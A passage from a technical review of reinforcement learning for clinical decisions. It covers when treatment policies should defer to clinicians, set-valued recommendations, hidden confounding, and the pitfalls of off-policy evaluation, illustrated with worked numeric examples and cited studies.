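| Raise it slightly | 60 of 80 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Raise it sharply | 13 of 16 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
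| Add a second drug | 4 of 4 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

All four intervals include the clinicians' survival rate of 0.735, so the policy defers. If 104 of 128 patients had survived a sharp increase, the same proportion as in the current data, the interval would run from 0.736 to 0.871 and the policy would act. Clinicians choose a sharp increase 8% of the time, so collecting 128 cases would take about 1,600 patients in this state. The slight increase has a smaller estimated benefit, so it would need about 3,300 cases, which would take more than 8,000 patients.

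Even these numbers are optimistic, because they don't include the uncertainty in 0.735 or correct for the policy having picked the sharp increase partly because its estimate happened to be high. On the other hand, if the estimate of 0.8125 is right, deferring means almost eight more deaths per 100 patients. An interval that includes zero means only that the records are inconclusive, so it isn't evidence that the clinician will choose better.

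Developers often train several neural networks and measure how much their estimates differ, because a network doesn't count the patients behind each estimate. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) uses five networks to estimate the action value of each treatment. The system queries an expert when the standard deviation of the five estimates for any treatment is more than about 20% of their mean, and it learns from the answers. In a simulator with five treatments, it queried the expert at 13.05% of steps, compared with 15.48% for a standard deep Q-learning method.

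Both the patients and the expert were simulated, and every method had a perfect safety score, so the result only shows that the system asked the expert less often. Under the rule, disagreement about a drug that the policy would never choose can trigger a question. The ratio becomes very large when estimated values are close to zero, so adding a constant to the values would change which cases the expert sees. Five networks trained on the same misleading records may also all select the same wrong treatment.

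### Rewarding the policy for deferring

Developers can also treat deferral as one more action and let the policy learn when to use it. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) did this for antibiotics, using 15,806 urine specimens from women treated at two Boston hospitals. Doctors had to choose among four drugs before the laboratory results arrived. Each infection was then tested against all four, so the team knew whether each drug would have worked. Such complete information is rare in medicine and removes most of the difficulties of judging a policy from records.

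Doctors chose an ineffective drug in 11.9% of the test cases and a broad-spectrum drug in 33.6%. Broad-spectrum drugs work more often, but their overuse promotes resistance. A policy that decided every case reduced these rates to 8.9% and 30.4%.

The team then added deferral, with the reward

reward for deferring = reward for the doctor's actual choice + λ

With λ = 0, the policy should defer only where doctors do at least as well, on average, as any single drug would. A larger λ makes it defer more. In the small example, deferring scores 0.735 + λ and a sharp increase scores 0.8125, so the policy defers if λ is above 0.0775. This threshold would be the same with 16 patients or 16,000, because the rule compares averages without accounting for their uncertainty.

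Once the policy deferred more than about 40% of cases, its advantage over doctors in the remaining cases grew. The last two columns show the improvement averaged over all patients, including those whose care didn't change.

| Cases deferred | Drop in ineffective drugs, decided cases | Drop in broad-spectrum drugs, decided cases | Drop in ineffective drugs, all patients | Drop in broad-spectrum drugs, all patients |
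|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points | 1.1 points | 11 points |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points | 0.5 points | 4 points |

The policy became better at finding the cases where doctors most needed help, but it helped far fewer patients, which may still be a good tradeoff. Boominathan and colleagues point out that doctors start to ignore computer alerts when they receive too many, so they may be more likely to use the policy's help if it intervenes less often.

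### Deferring before it is too late

An antibiotic prescription is a single decision, but intensive care involves a series of decisions, so when the policy defers also matters. Suppose a patient will survive with probability 0.80 if the clinician takes over now, and 0.74 if the policy chooses the treatment for another four hours first. A rule based only on survival over the next four hours may not defer, because the patient will almost certainly survive that long either way.

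Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Their policy defers if

P(value of waiting < value of deferring now − c) > τ

Here c is the penalty for using the clinician's time and τ is a threshold. The probability comes from sampling many models that describe how patients change and are consistent with the records. In the example, waiting lowers survival by 0.06, so the policy defers if c is below 0.06 and the estimates are reasonably certain.

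The table compares this method with an earlier one by Mozannar and Sontag, which treats each step separately. Higher values are better, and they don't include the penalty for deferring.

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | Step-by-step deferral | Sequential deferral | Decisions deferred by the sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | −15.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
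| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 46% |

The comparison with the policy alone is too easy, because Joshi's team designed the first policy to make bad choices in certain states and trained the diabetes policy on patients whose physiology they then changed. The combination also beat the expert, which is more impressive, though in the first HIV case the difference is within the margin of error. The experts were all computer programs or set courses of treatment rather than practicing clinicians, so the experiments didn't test deferring to someone who can get tired or overlook a request.

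Joshi and colleagues also split the uncertainty behind a deferral into the part that comes from having too few records and the part that comes from patients' unpredictability, so that the clinician can see why the policy deferred. In the two cases they examined, having too few records accounted for only about 1% of the variance, so collecting more records would hardly have made the outcome easier to predict.

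### Offering several treatments

When several treatments look about equally good, a policy can offer all of them. The clinician can then choose on grounds that the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, call this a set-valued policy. It offers every treatment that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

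V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy, and ζ is the shortfall the developer will accept. The Q-value is calculated as if the clinician will pick the worst offered treatment at every later step. Without that precaution, a 5% shortfall at each of 18 steps could reduce the value to 0.95¹⁸, or about 40% of the best possible.

In the small example, with the second drug excluded, a ζ of 0.05 allows only the sharp increase, and a ζ of 0.10 also allows the slight increase. The allowed set depends on the estimated differences between treatments, so the policy can recommend only the sharp increase based on evidence from 16 patients.

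Tang's team tested the method on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. With ζ at 0.05, half of the 750 states had more than one option. Most of the alternatives were neighboring doses, which makes clinical sense. Offering them lowered the policy's value by 8% on one estimate and 3% on another, compared with always giving the single best treatment.

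A less plausible result is that the method sometimes classed the highest doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that the highest doses and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. But the records may contain too few comparable untreated patients, as with Gottesman's sepsis policies.

Healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. The team attributes this to treatment mattering less when a patient is stable, but the formula also gives sicker patients fewer options, whatever the evidence. Survival scored +100 and death −100, so a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, and a 5% shortfall allows treatments up to 4.5 points worse. A patient with a 60% chance has a value of 20, and the allowance is only 1 point. If the chance is below 50%, the value is negative and no treatment can satisfy the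 inequality, so the method falls back on the single best treatment.

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, base the set on uncertainty instead. Their simpler method has three steps:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the outcome of each treatment.
2. Find the treatment with the highest lower limit.
3. Offer every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high.

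In the small example, the slight increase has the highest lower limit, 0.645. All four options have upper limits above that, so the policy offers all of them and defers fully to the clinician. With 1,600 patients in the same proportions and the second drug excluded, the sharp increase has the highest lower limit, 0.736. The slight increase stays in the set because its upper limit, 0.782, is above that value, while holding the dose drops out because its upper limit, 0.731, is below it.

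If the intervals are valid, the set contains a best treatment with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%. But a set can satisfy this guarantee by including nearly every treatment. In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for some patients and a third was best for the rest. With intervals from a linear model, the method offered exactly the right set to 81% of the first group and 100% of the second. With intervals from a random forest, the figures were only 31% and 18%, and the method offered 2.64 treatments on average.

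The second method uses conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff by checking predictions on patients held back from training. An existing policy labels each of these patients with the treatment it ranks highest. The method scores every treatment by how far its estimated outcome falls below that of the best alternative. It then finds the cutoff that would include about 90% of the labeled treatments, and offers new patients every treatment whose score falls within that cutoff.

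The labels are only guesses, because nobody knows which treatment was best. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore replace a share of them with random treatments, which widens the sets. They prove that the guarantee holds if the share is large enough, but the required share depends on unknown quantities.

They applied the conformal method to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment with six possible hormone doses. As they reduced the share of random labels, the high doses dropped out of the set first while the middle ones stayed. Most patients' sets still contained several doses, so a clinician could choose the lowest one to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries.

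The team used 32,480 trauma care records to decide who should receive a massive blood transfusion. The policy they selected used confidence intervals and deferred to the clinician in 15% of test cases. All the methods had estimated outcomes close to the clinicians', so there is little sign that letting the policy decide the other 85% would help patients.

The value of a set also depends on what clinicians choose from it. If they choose at random between the slight and sharp increases in the small example, expected survival is 0.78. If they keep their old preference of five to one for the slight increase, it is 0.76. Fuentes-Vicente's team propose random choice as a cautious estimate because they assume that clinicians do better than chance, but in this example clinicians who kept their old preference would do worse.

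### When the clinician sees something the record lacks

All the rules so far measure uncertainty from the records, but hidden confounding can make a wrong estimate look certain. In the small example, clinicians held the dose or raised it slightly for 180 patients. Suppose they also felt each patient's hands but didn't record what they found. Warm hands suggest that the blood vessels are too relaxed, which a vasopressor corrects. Cold hands suggest a weak heart, which a higher dose may strain.

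| Hands | Patients | Clinicians' choice | True survival if held | True survival if raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | Raise slightly | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Cold | 100 | Hold | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The record contains only the clinicians' choices and their results, so it shows 0.75 survival for raising the dose and 0.70 for holding it, as before. A policy trained on it would raise everyone's dose and predict 0.75 survival. The next table shows what would really happen.

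| Policy | True survival |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, who use the sign | 0.722 |
| Hold for everyone | 0.678 |
| Choose at random, at the clinicians' rates | 0.660 |
| Raise for everyone | 0.639 |
| Do the opposite of the clinicians | 0.594 |

More records of the same kind would increase the policy's confidence without correcting its error. The third row shows why falling back to clinicians' rates for rare treatments cannot replace asking the clinician.

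*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a similar case with hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the parallel randomized trial, researchers had to stop the therapy early because it caused a dangerous increase in the disease. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

Imitation can also fail even if the new policy can see the hidden sign. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies expert records that omit a factor the policy can observe in use. In the example, the records show that clinicians raised the dose for 44% of patients. If 44% of the recorded patients had warm hands, clinicians must have raised the dose for those patients. But if the hospital served a different mix of patients,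 in unknown proportions, the same records would also fit clinicians who raised the dose for cold hands. An imitator that picks the wrong rule does the opposite of the clinicians, which is the worst policy in the table.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such failures are possible when the factor affects the reward but not how patients' recorded states change, and how often it occurs may differ between the records and real use. If the factor doesn't affect the reward, the expert's behavior can still be copied safely. They also show that a policy can recover by learning from rewards during use, but in a hospital that would mean experimenting on patients.

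### Assuming a limit on hidden confounding

If hidden factors can have any effect, records alone can't establish that a policy is better than current care. Researchers therefore assume a limit. The usual assumption concerns the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it:

1/Λ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Λ

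Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the recorded odds of an increase are 80 to 100, a probability of 0.44. With Λ = 1.2, a patient's true probability given the hidden factor could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.49.

In this example, for values of Λ up to about 2.3, if the patients whose dose was held had received an increase, their death rate could have been up to Λ times higher or lower than that of the patients who did receive one. Likewise, if the patients who received an increase had not, their death rate could have been up to Λ times higher or lower than that of the held group. With Λ = 1.2, survival after an increase could be as low as 0.70 in the held group, and survival without one could be as high as 0.75 in the raised group. Survival would then be 0.722 whichever treatment everyone received, and the apparent benefit of an increase would disappear.

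| Λ | Possible benefit of raising the dose | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Raise |
| 1.1 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Raise |
| 1.2 | 0.00 to 0.10 | Defer |
| 1.5 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Defer |
| 2 | −0.16 to 0.25 | Defer |

These ranges do not account for chance. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one interval and defer to the clinician if that interval includes both benefit and harm. With 180 patients, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.18. A hundred times as many patients would narrow this to about 0.04 to 0.06, but the ranges in the table would stay the same. Only measuring the missing factor, here whether patients' hands are warm, would justify a smaller Λ.

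Gutman's team apply their framework to heart failure patients who develop kidney injury in the hospital. Removing fluid with diuretics relieves congestion but can reduce blood flow to the organs, so doctors have to decide how much to give. The team recommend choosing a single decision at a fixed time, with few options, and asking clinicians what they know at that moment. This helps identify possible confounders before anyone trains a model. The team report that their policies could improve on current practice, but that estimate also comes from records.

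Kallus and Zhou use the limit to improve on a baseline policy without deferring. For each candidate policy, they find the hidden confounding within the limit that would make it look worst against the baseline. They then choose the candidate whose worst case is best. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) writes this worst-case regret as

largest value of Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

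Here λᵢ is patient i's contribution to the estimated difference between the policies. The weight wᵢ corrects for how likely the patient was to receive the recorded treatment, and may vary within a range set by the limit. The baseline has zero regret against itself, so the method departs from it only if another policy improves on it even in the worst case. Kallus and Zhou guarantee that, with enough data, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline if the true confounding is within the limit. In a test that combined the hormone study with its trial, ordinary policy learning caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline.

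The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that, with no restriction on the form of the policy, the best policy of this kind keeps the baseline's decision wherever the interval includes zero. With Λ = 1.5 in the example, a hospital would continue to hold or raise the dose, whichever its baseline was.

Researchers often want current clinical practice as the baseline, but a rule based on the record can't reproduce it if clinicians use information the record lacks. A rule that chooses at random, at the same rates as the clinicians, has a true survival of 0.660. A policy that holds the dose for everyone improves on that, at 0.678, but still does worse than the clinicians, at 0.722. To protect patients from such a policy, the fallback has to be the clinician in person.

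### Learning to defer under hidden confounding

Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, combine the limit on hidden confounding with learned deferral. They consider a choice between two treatments and use the limit to calculate the highest and lowest possible average outcome of each. They then assign costs:

cost of giving a treatment = highest outcome of the other treatment − lowest outcome of this one

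cost of deferring = lowest outcome of the treatment the clinician did not choose − the patient's actual outcome

Finally, they train a policy to choose one of the two treatments or defer to the clinician, keeping the total penalty low. The penalty for deferring is small where the clinicians' patients did well compared with how they might have done on the other treatment.

| Λ | Cost of raising | Cost of holding | Average cost of deferring | Cheapest choice |
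|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.006 | Raise |
| 1.1 | −0.024 | 0.076 | −0.008 | Raise |
| 1.2 | 0.000 | 0.100 | −0.022 | Defer |
| 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.163 | −0.063 | Defer |

Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer a version that defers less, in which the cost of deferring uses the highest outcome of the other treatment instead of the lowest. At Λ = 1.2, that cost is 0.028 and the policy raises the dose. So two reasonable definitions of the cost lead to opposite decisions for the same patients.

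If the calculated outcome ranges are valid, the combined system provably does no worse than the clinician or the model alone. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, it did better than both. It also outperformed an earlier deferral method by Gao and Yin, which learns mainly from patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy's. No clinicians took part in these tests.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the true confounding is within the limit, which nobody can check from the records. In the example with warm and cold hands, clinicians followed the sign every time, so no finite Λ is large enough. A developer who assumed a Λ of 1.1 would raise everyone's dose and lose about eight more patients per 100 than the clinicians did. Developers usually choose Λ by looking at how strongly the recorded factors influence treatment, but the missing factors may be stronger.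 Ghoummaid and Shalit note that developers can also tune Λ to reach a desired rate of deferral. That may be practical, but a value chosen to suit the staff's workload no longer describes the confounding.

The method also assumes that clinicians will treat deferred patients as they treated similar ones in the past. Because the cost of deferring includes each patient's actual outcome, a few chance deaths can make deferral look bad in a small group. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outcome ranges. The more the ranges for the two treatments overlap, the more likely its policy is to defer.

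### Using the clinician's choice as information

Deferral gives the clinician the whole decision. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet worked out an alternative, in which the policy uses what the clinician intends to do as an input. Ghoummaid and Shalit explain that such a policy can do strictly better than any policy based on the recorded data alone, because the clinician's choice may reflect information the record lacks.

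In the example, clinicians intend to hold the dose only when the patient's hands are cold. Suppose a trial found that such patients have a survival rate of 0.80 with the second drug. The policy could then defer to the clinician when they intend to raise the dose, and recommend the second drug when they intend to hold it. Survival would be 0.778, compared with 0.722 under the clinicians' own decisions, although the policy has no direct data on the patient's hands. The clinicians' intentions are useful here even though half of the resulting decisions could be improved.

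This needs data that hospitals rarely collect. If clinicians always carried out their intentions, the records would contain only two of the four survival rates in the table of warm and cold hands. The rates for patients who received a different treatment from the one the clinician intended would be missing. A trial could measure the missing rates by recording the clinician's intention before assigning the treatment at random, where that is ethical.

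The stated intention must also continue to reflect the clinician's own judgment. If clinicians see the policy's advice before stating their intention, they may simply repeat it. Once they learn that "hold" leads to a second drug, they may answer differently for patients they don't want to receive that drug.

### Whether clinicians do better on the deferred cases

Deferral is most justified when the clinician has relevant information that the policy lacks. It is less justified when the policy defers because the records contain few similar patients, since clinicians may also have seen few of them and these cases may be the hardest for everyone. In the antibiotic study, by contrast, the policy learned to defer where doctors had done well, so the deferred cases were probably easier for doctors than the others.

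The premise is hard to test because the records show only how patients fared under their clinicians, so how they would have fared under the policy has to be estimated. A policy that defers because of uncertainty does so in the cases where that estimate is least reliable. Boominathan et al. avoided the problem because they had test results for every drug. For most treatments, a hospital would need a trial in which some clinicians see the policy's best guess for deferred cases and others don't.

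Deferral may also change how clinicians work. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that methods for learning to defer treat the human as a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. But if a policy takes over routine cases, clinicians get less practice with them and spend more of the day on difficult ones. They may also read a deferral as a warning that the case is hard, or ignore it because it contains no advice.

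Deferring can create a considerable workload. A 20-bed intensive care unit with four-hour steps has 120 decisions a day. Deferring 13% of them, the rate at which Qin's system queried its expert, would mean about 16 requests a day, and deferring half would mean 60. Clinicians already make all of these decisions, so a policy that gives no recommendation when it defers adds little work, but one that requires an immediate answer interrupts the care of other patients.

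Suppose a policy decides half the cases and saves two more patients per 100 among them. If the interruptions cause two more deaths per 100 in the deferred half, they cancel the benefit. None of these deferral studies would have detected these extra deaths, because they took the experts' decisions from old records or a simulator.

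## Estimating a policy's value before it is used

Trying an unproven treatment policy on patients just to see how well it works would be unethical, so researchers use existing records to estimate how it would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation. Most of the results described so far are such estimates, and some were plainly wrong. One policy was estimated to prevent almost nine in ten deaths, and another scored above the maximum possible value. These errors have known causes, and a careful study can report whether they affect its own results.

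### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives the most weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight w is the product, over every step of the stay, of

π(a | s) / μ̂(a | s)

The numerator is the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the clinicians' estimated probability of choosing it. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards G:

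value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a policy gives everyone in the small example a slight dose increase. Each of the 80 patients who received one has a weight of 1/0.40 = 2.5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. Estimated survival is therefore 60/80 = 0.75.

The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment. Its typical failure is that a few patients carry most of the weight, which the effective sample size reveals:

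ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The result equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when a single patient dominates.

| Policy | Predicted survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug for everyone | 1.00 | 4 |
| Sharp increase for everyone | 0.813 | 16 |
| Minimum of 10 patients | 0.816 | 17 |
| Divergence penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.800 | 63 |
| Slight increase for everyone | 0.750 | 80 |
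| Best of 4 draws | 0.783 | 96 |
| Divergence penalty, α = 1 | 0.738 | 199 |
| Clinician policy | 0.735 | 200 |

At α = 0.1, each of the four patients given the second drug has a weight of 11, while each patient whose dose clinicians held has a weight of 0.55. In general, the policies with the highest predicted survival have predictions based on the fewest patients.

A confidence interval doesn't always reveal the problem. Many researchers calculate one by bootstrapping, which means redrawing patients at random from the records many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. All four patients given the second drug survived, so every redrawn sample that includes any of them gives a survival rate of 100%. The interval therefore has zero width, even though it is based on only four patients.

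A large effective sample size doesn't rule out bias from hidden confounding, though.

### The effect of long stays

If a policy always makes the same choice in a given state, any patient whose clinician did something else even once gets zero weight. If the policy agrees with clinicians in 90% of steps and agreements are independent, only about 12% of 20-step courses (0.9²⁰) match it at every step. At 70% agreement, about one course in 1,250 does. In real records, agreement clusters within patients, so more courses match. But many of the matching courses belong to patients who needed little treatment, and this bias favored the no-treatment policy in the AI Clinician dispute.

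Policies that spread their choices over several treatments keep more patients in the estimate, but the weights still multiply across steps. If every step of a 20-step stay were like the small example, the effective sample size with α = 1 would still be about 94% of the patients. With α = 0.1, it would fall from 31% after one step to about one effective patient for every 12 billion recorded after 20 steps.

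Staying close to what clinicians do therefore makes a policy easier to evaluate, but not necessarily safer. A policy that copies a common mistake is easy to evaluate but still harmful. A guideline treatment that clinicians rarely gave may be safe, but the records contain too few cases to confirm it. Some of Den Hengst's ventilator policies had an effective sample size close to zero, even though they always followed their rule.

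### Limiting divergence to get a usable estimate

In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe added a divergence penalty for this reason. Their Delft study used data from 7,281 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV. The policy chose one of five levels of driving pressure every eight hours for up to a week. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death.

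The researchers first trained 40 policies without a penalty, each on a different random division of the patients. The estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 points, and 19 of the 40 policies did not beat the clinicians. The best of the 40 would have looked impressive if reported alone. In the evaluation of one high-scoring policy, two of the 1,457 test patients carried 71% of the weight. Bootstrapping had made this policy look good, but its lower confidence limit fell once the researchers removed those two patients.

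The penalty increased the effective sample size, as intended. Without it, the effective sample size on the training data was about 10 patients. With a penalty weight of 2, it was about 60% of the training patients and 40% of the test patients. But the average advantage over clinicians on the test patients stayed close to zero whatever the penalty weight, so the apparent improvement disappeared with better evaluation.

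Volkers and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy directly for a large effective sample size. Nearly every patient in the training data then counted equally, but on the test data the effective sample size was only 10% of the number of patients. Because the weights from each step are multiplied, high weights at some steps had offset low weights at others. In one stay, the policy gave the recorded first choice a 4% probability, compared with 71% for clinicians. At most later steps, it gave the recorded choice almost twice the probability that clinicians did, so the final weight was an unremarkable 3.3. A developer can therefore trust the effective sample size only on patients the policy didn't train on.

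The estimate also depends on the model of clinicians' behavior. Clinicians left the driving pressure unchanged in 53% of decisions, and adding the previous setting to the model's input raised its accuracy from about 30% to 61%. Earlier ventilator studies had left this input out. Including the previous treatment can lead a treatment policy to merely copy it, as seems to have happened in Ren and Liao's imitating model, but a clinician model should predict when clinicians repeat the previous treatment.

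### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model to predict the total reward after each treatment if the new policy makes every later decision. It repeatedly minimizes

loss = average of [Q(s, a) − r − γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q_old(s′, a′)]²

Q_old is the model from the previous round. For the next state, the method averages over the actions the tested policy might choose, whereas Q-learning takes the highest value. The policy's estimated value is then the average of Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a) over the patients' first states.

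Because the method uses no weights, it can learn from every patient, including those whose clinicians departed from the policy. Like Q-learning, it typically fails when the policy would choose a treatment that nobody received, because Q_old has to extrapolate that treatment's value. The output is a single number that does not show whether four patients or four thousand support it.

Some studies report the policy's own Q-values, which include the overestimates that an evaluation should catch. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared these values with fitted estimates in about 450 training runs on Korean stroke records and found that the policies' own values were 5 to 131 times higher. Importance weighting did not help in that study because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients.

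Researchers can test fitted Q-evaluation by applying it to the clinicians' own decisions, whose actual results they know. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, did this with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients, keeping each decision at the time it occurred. The estimates for the clinicians and for a cloned policy closely matched the returns in the records. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning scored higher than cloning.

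This check is worth doing, but it covers only treatments that clinicians gave. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate when the learned policies choose different treatments, and any improvement over clinicians would have to come from those choices. Frost and Harris acknowledge the risk of extrapolation and had not yet compared their results with another method. Their scores also changed when they trained the same algorithms with the real intervals between decisions instead of equal ones.

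### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's predictions and uses weighted patients to correct them. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Σ π(a | sᵢ) × Q(sᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × [Gᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]

The second part is the model's prediction error for the treatment the patient received, multiplied by the patient's weight. For longer stays, the method applies the same kind of correction at each step.

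Suppose that, in the small example, a model wrongly predicts 0.90 survival after a slight increase. Average survival among the 80 patients who received one was 0.15 lower than predicted. Each of these patients has a weight of 2.5, so the average correction over all 200 patients is −0.15, which brings the estimate back to 0.75. With enough patients, the estimate is accurate if either of the method's two models is right.

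Often both models are wrong. If the clinician model also assigns the slight increase a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.40, each weight is four times too large. The correction becomes −0.60 and the estimate falls to 0.30, which is much further from 0.75 than the uncorrected prediction of 0.90.

Many studies now report several estimates of a policy's value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives four for each policy, including one from simulated patients. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) used three to compare clinicians with a policy that had a small divergence penalty.

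| Method | Policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

All three methods estimate a higher value for the policy than for the clinicians, by 0.30 to 0.66 points. But their estimates for the same clinicians differ by about nine points, far more than the estimated improvement. The three results also come from the same test patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

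The choice of estimation method can determine whether a study finds a difference between policies. *Learning from the Unseen* compared always giving sepsis patients intravenous treatment with never giving it, using a score for which lower is better. One method gave 66.3 for always treating and 67.2 for never treating, with overlapping confidence intervals. Allowing for errors in the recorded treatments changed the scores to 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared cloning with conservative and batch-constrained Q-learning and found widely varying estimates with overlapping intervals.

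### Simple baselines

A simple way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to a policy that nobody would use. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, did this with MIMIC-III sepsis records. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, three rewards, nine measures and 13 groups of patients. Five of the policies were naive rules, such as random doses or the maximum dose of both treatments.

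The table shows some results for a reward based on an early-warning score, where values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average return was −4.39.

| Policy | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

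Random doses scored higher than the clinicians, the imitating model and conservative Q-learning under importance weighting. The doubly robust method scored every policy far above the clinicians and ranked maximum doses for everyone second. Results like these discredit the estimates. Deep Q-learning came first by both methods, which is all a reader would have seen if the comparison had left out the naive rules of giving random or maximum doses.

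The winner also depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning won most often when the reward was based on the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning won most often when it was based on survival. With a reward based on the SOFA score, imitation won more often than any reinforcement learning method. A study that reports only one reward and one measure could therefore favor almost any of these methods, even if it reports its results accurately.

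Luo and colleagues attributed part of the problem to treatments that clinicians rarely choose. The clinician model made its largest errors on treatments to which it assigned low probabilities, and importance weighting divides by those probabilities. Raghu's team had recommended using calibrated probabilities, but in Luo's study a standard calibration method pushed more of them toward 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger.

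Conservative Q-learning clearly beat imitation in one group, patients who improved quickly but erratically. However, Luo and colleagues defined the groups by how patients' scores changed during the stay, so a clinician treating a patient doesn't yet know which group the patient will fall into. Groups defined by condition at admission would be more useful.

### Changing the reward

Testing a policy with a reward it wasn't trained on can show whether it learned good treatment or just how to score well on its training reward. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* calls this cross off-policy evaluation. Its team trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions of ventilated Covid-19 patients and evaluated 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 performed well. The team then changed the reward's weights on hourly gas exchange and the final outcome, and found that 44% of the 17,182 were suboptimal.

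About 9,600 policies still passed. With so many candidates and so few patients, some probably passed by luck, and changing the reward doesn't help with that because the patients are the same. The same study's limit on sudden changes in PEEP and oxygen works even if the evaluation is wrong.

Rhee changed the reward in another way, by subtracting the outcome that a separate model predicted using each patient's condition at admission. Before this change, the reward was based mainly on disability after three months, and a policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots seemed to beat physicians by 0.0101 points in 44,894 stroke patients (p = 0.0002). After it, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). In a similar test with disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

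Rhee's explanation is that the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients already were, and that the evaluation counted this as a treatment effect. But in an exact calculation the subtraction would not change the advantage, because it depends only on the patient's starting condition and so lowers every policy's value equally, as in potential-based shaping. The drop therefore suggests that errors in the fitted values had produced most of the advantage, although the new reward also left out separate terms for death and good recovery. Either way, the test showed that the result was fragile. Even the original advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference in disability that matters to patients.

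A single value can also obscure the treatment choices behind it. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, used records of similar patients to simulate each patient's course. They reported the gain in blood oxygen and how often the policy chose aggressive ventilator settings. Clinicians can judge these two measures far more easily than a score such as 0.87.

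### When care happened to match the policy

Agreement with clinicians shows how closely a policy matches what they already do, but not whether it improves on their decisions, because a perfect copy would score highest. In Luo's tests, implicit Q-learning agreed most closely with clinicians but had the worst importance-weighted value with the early-warning reward.

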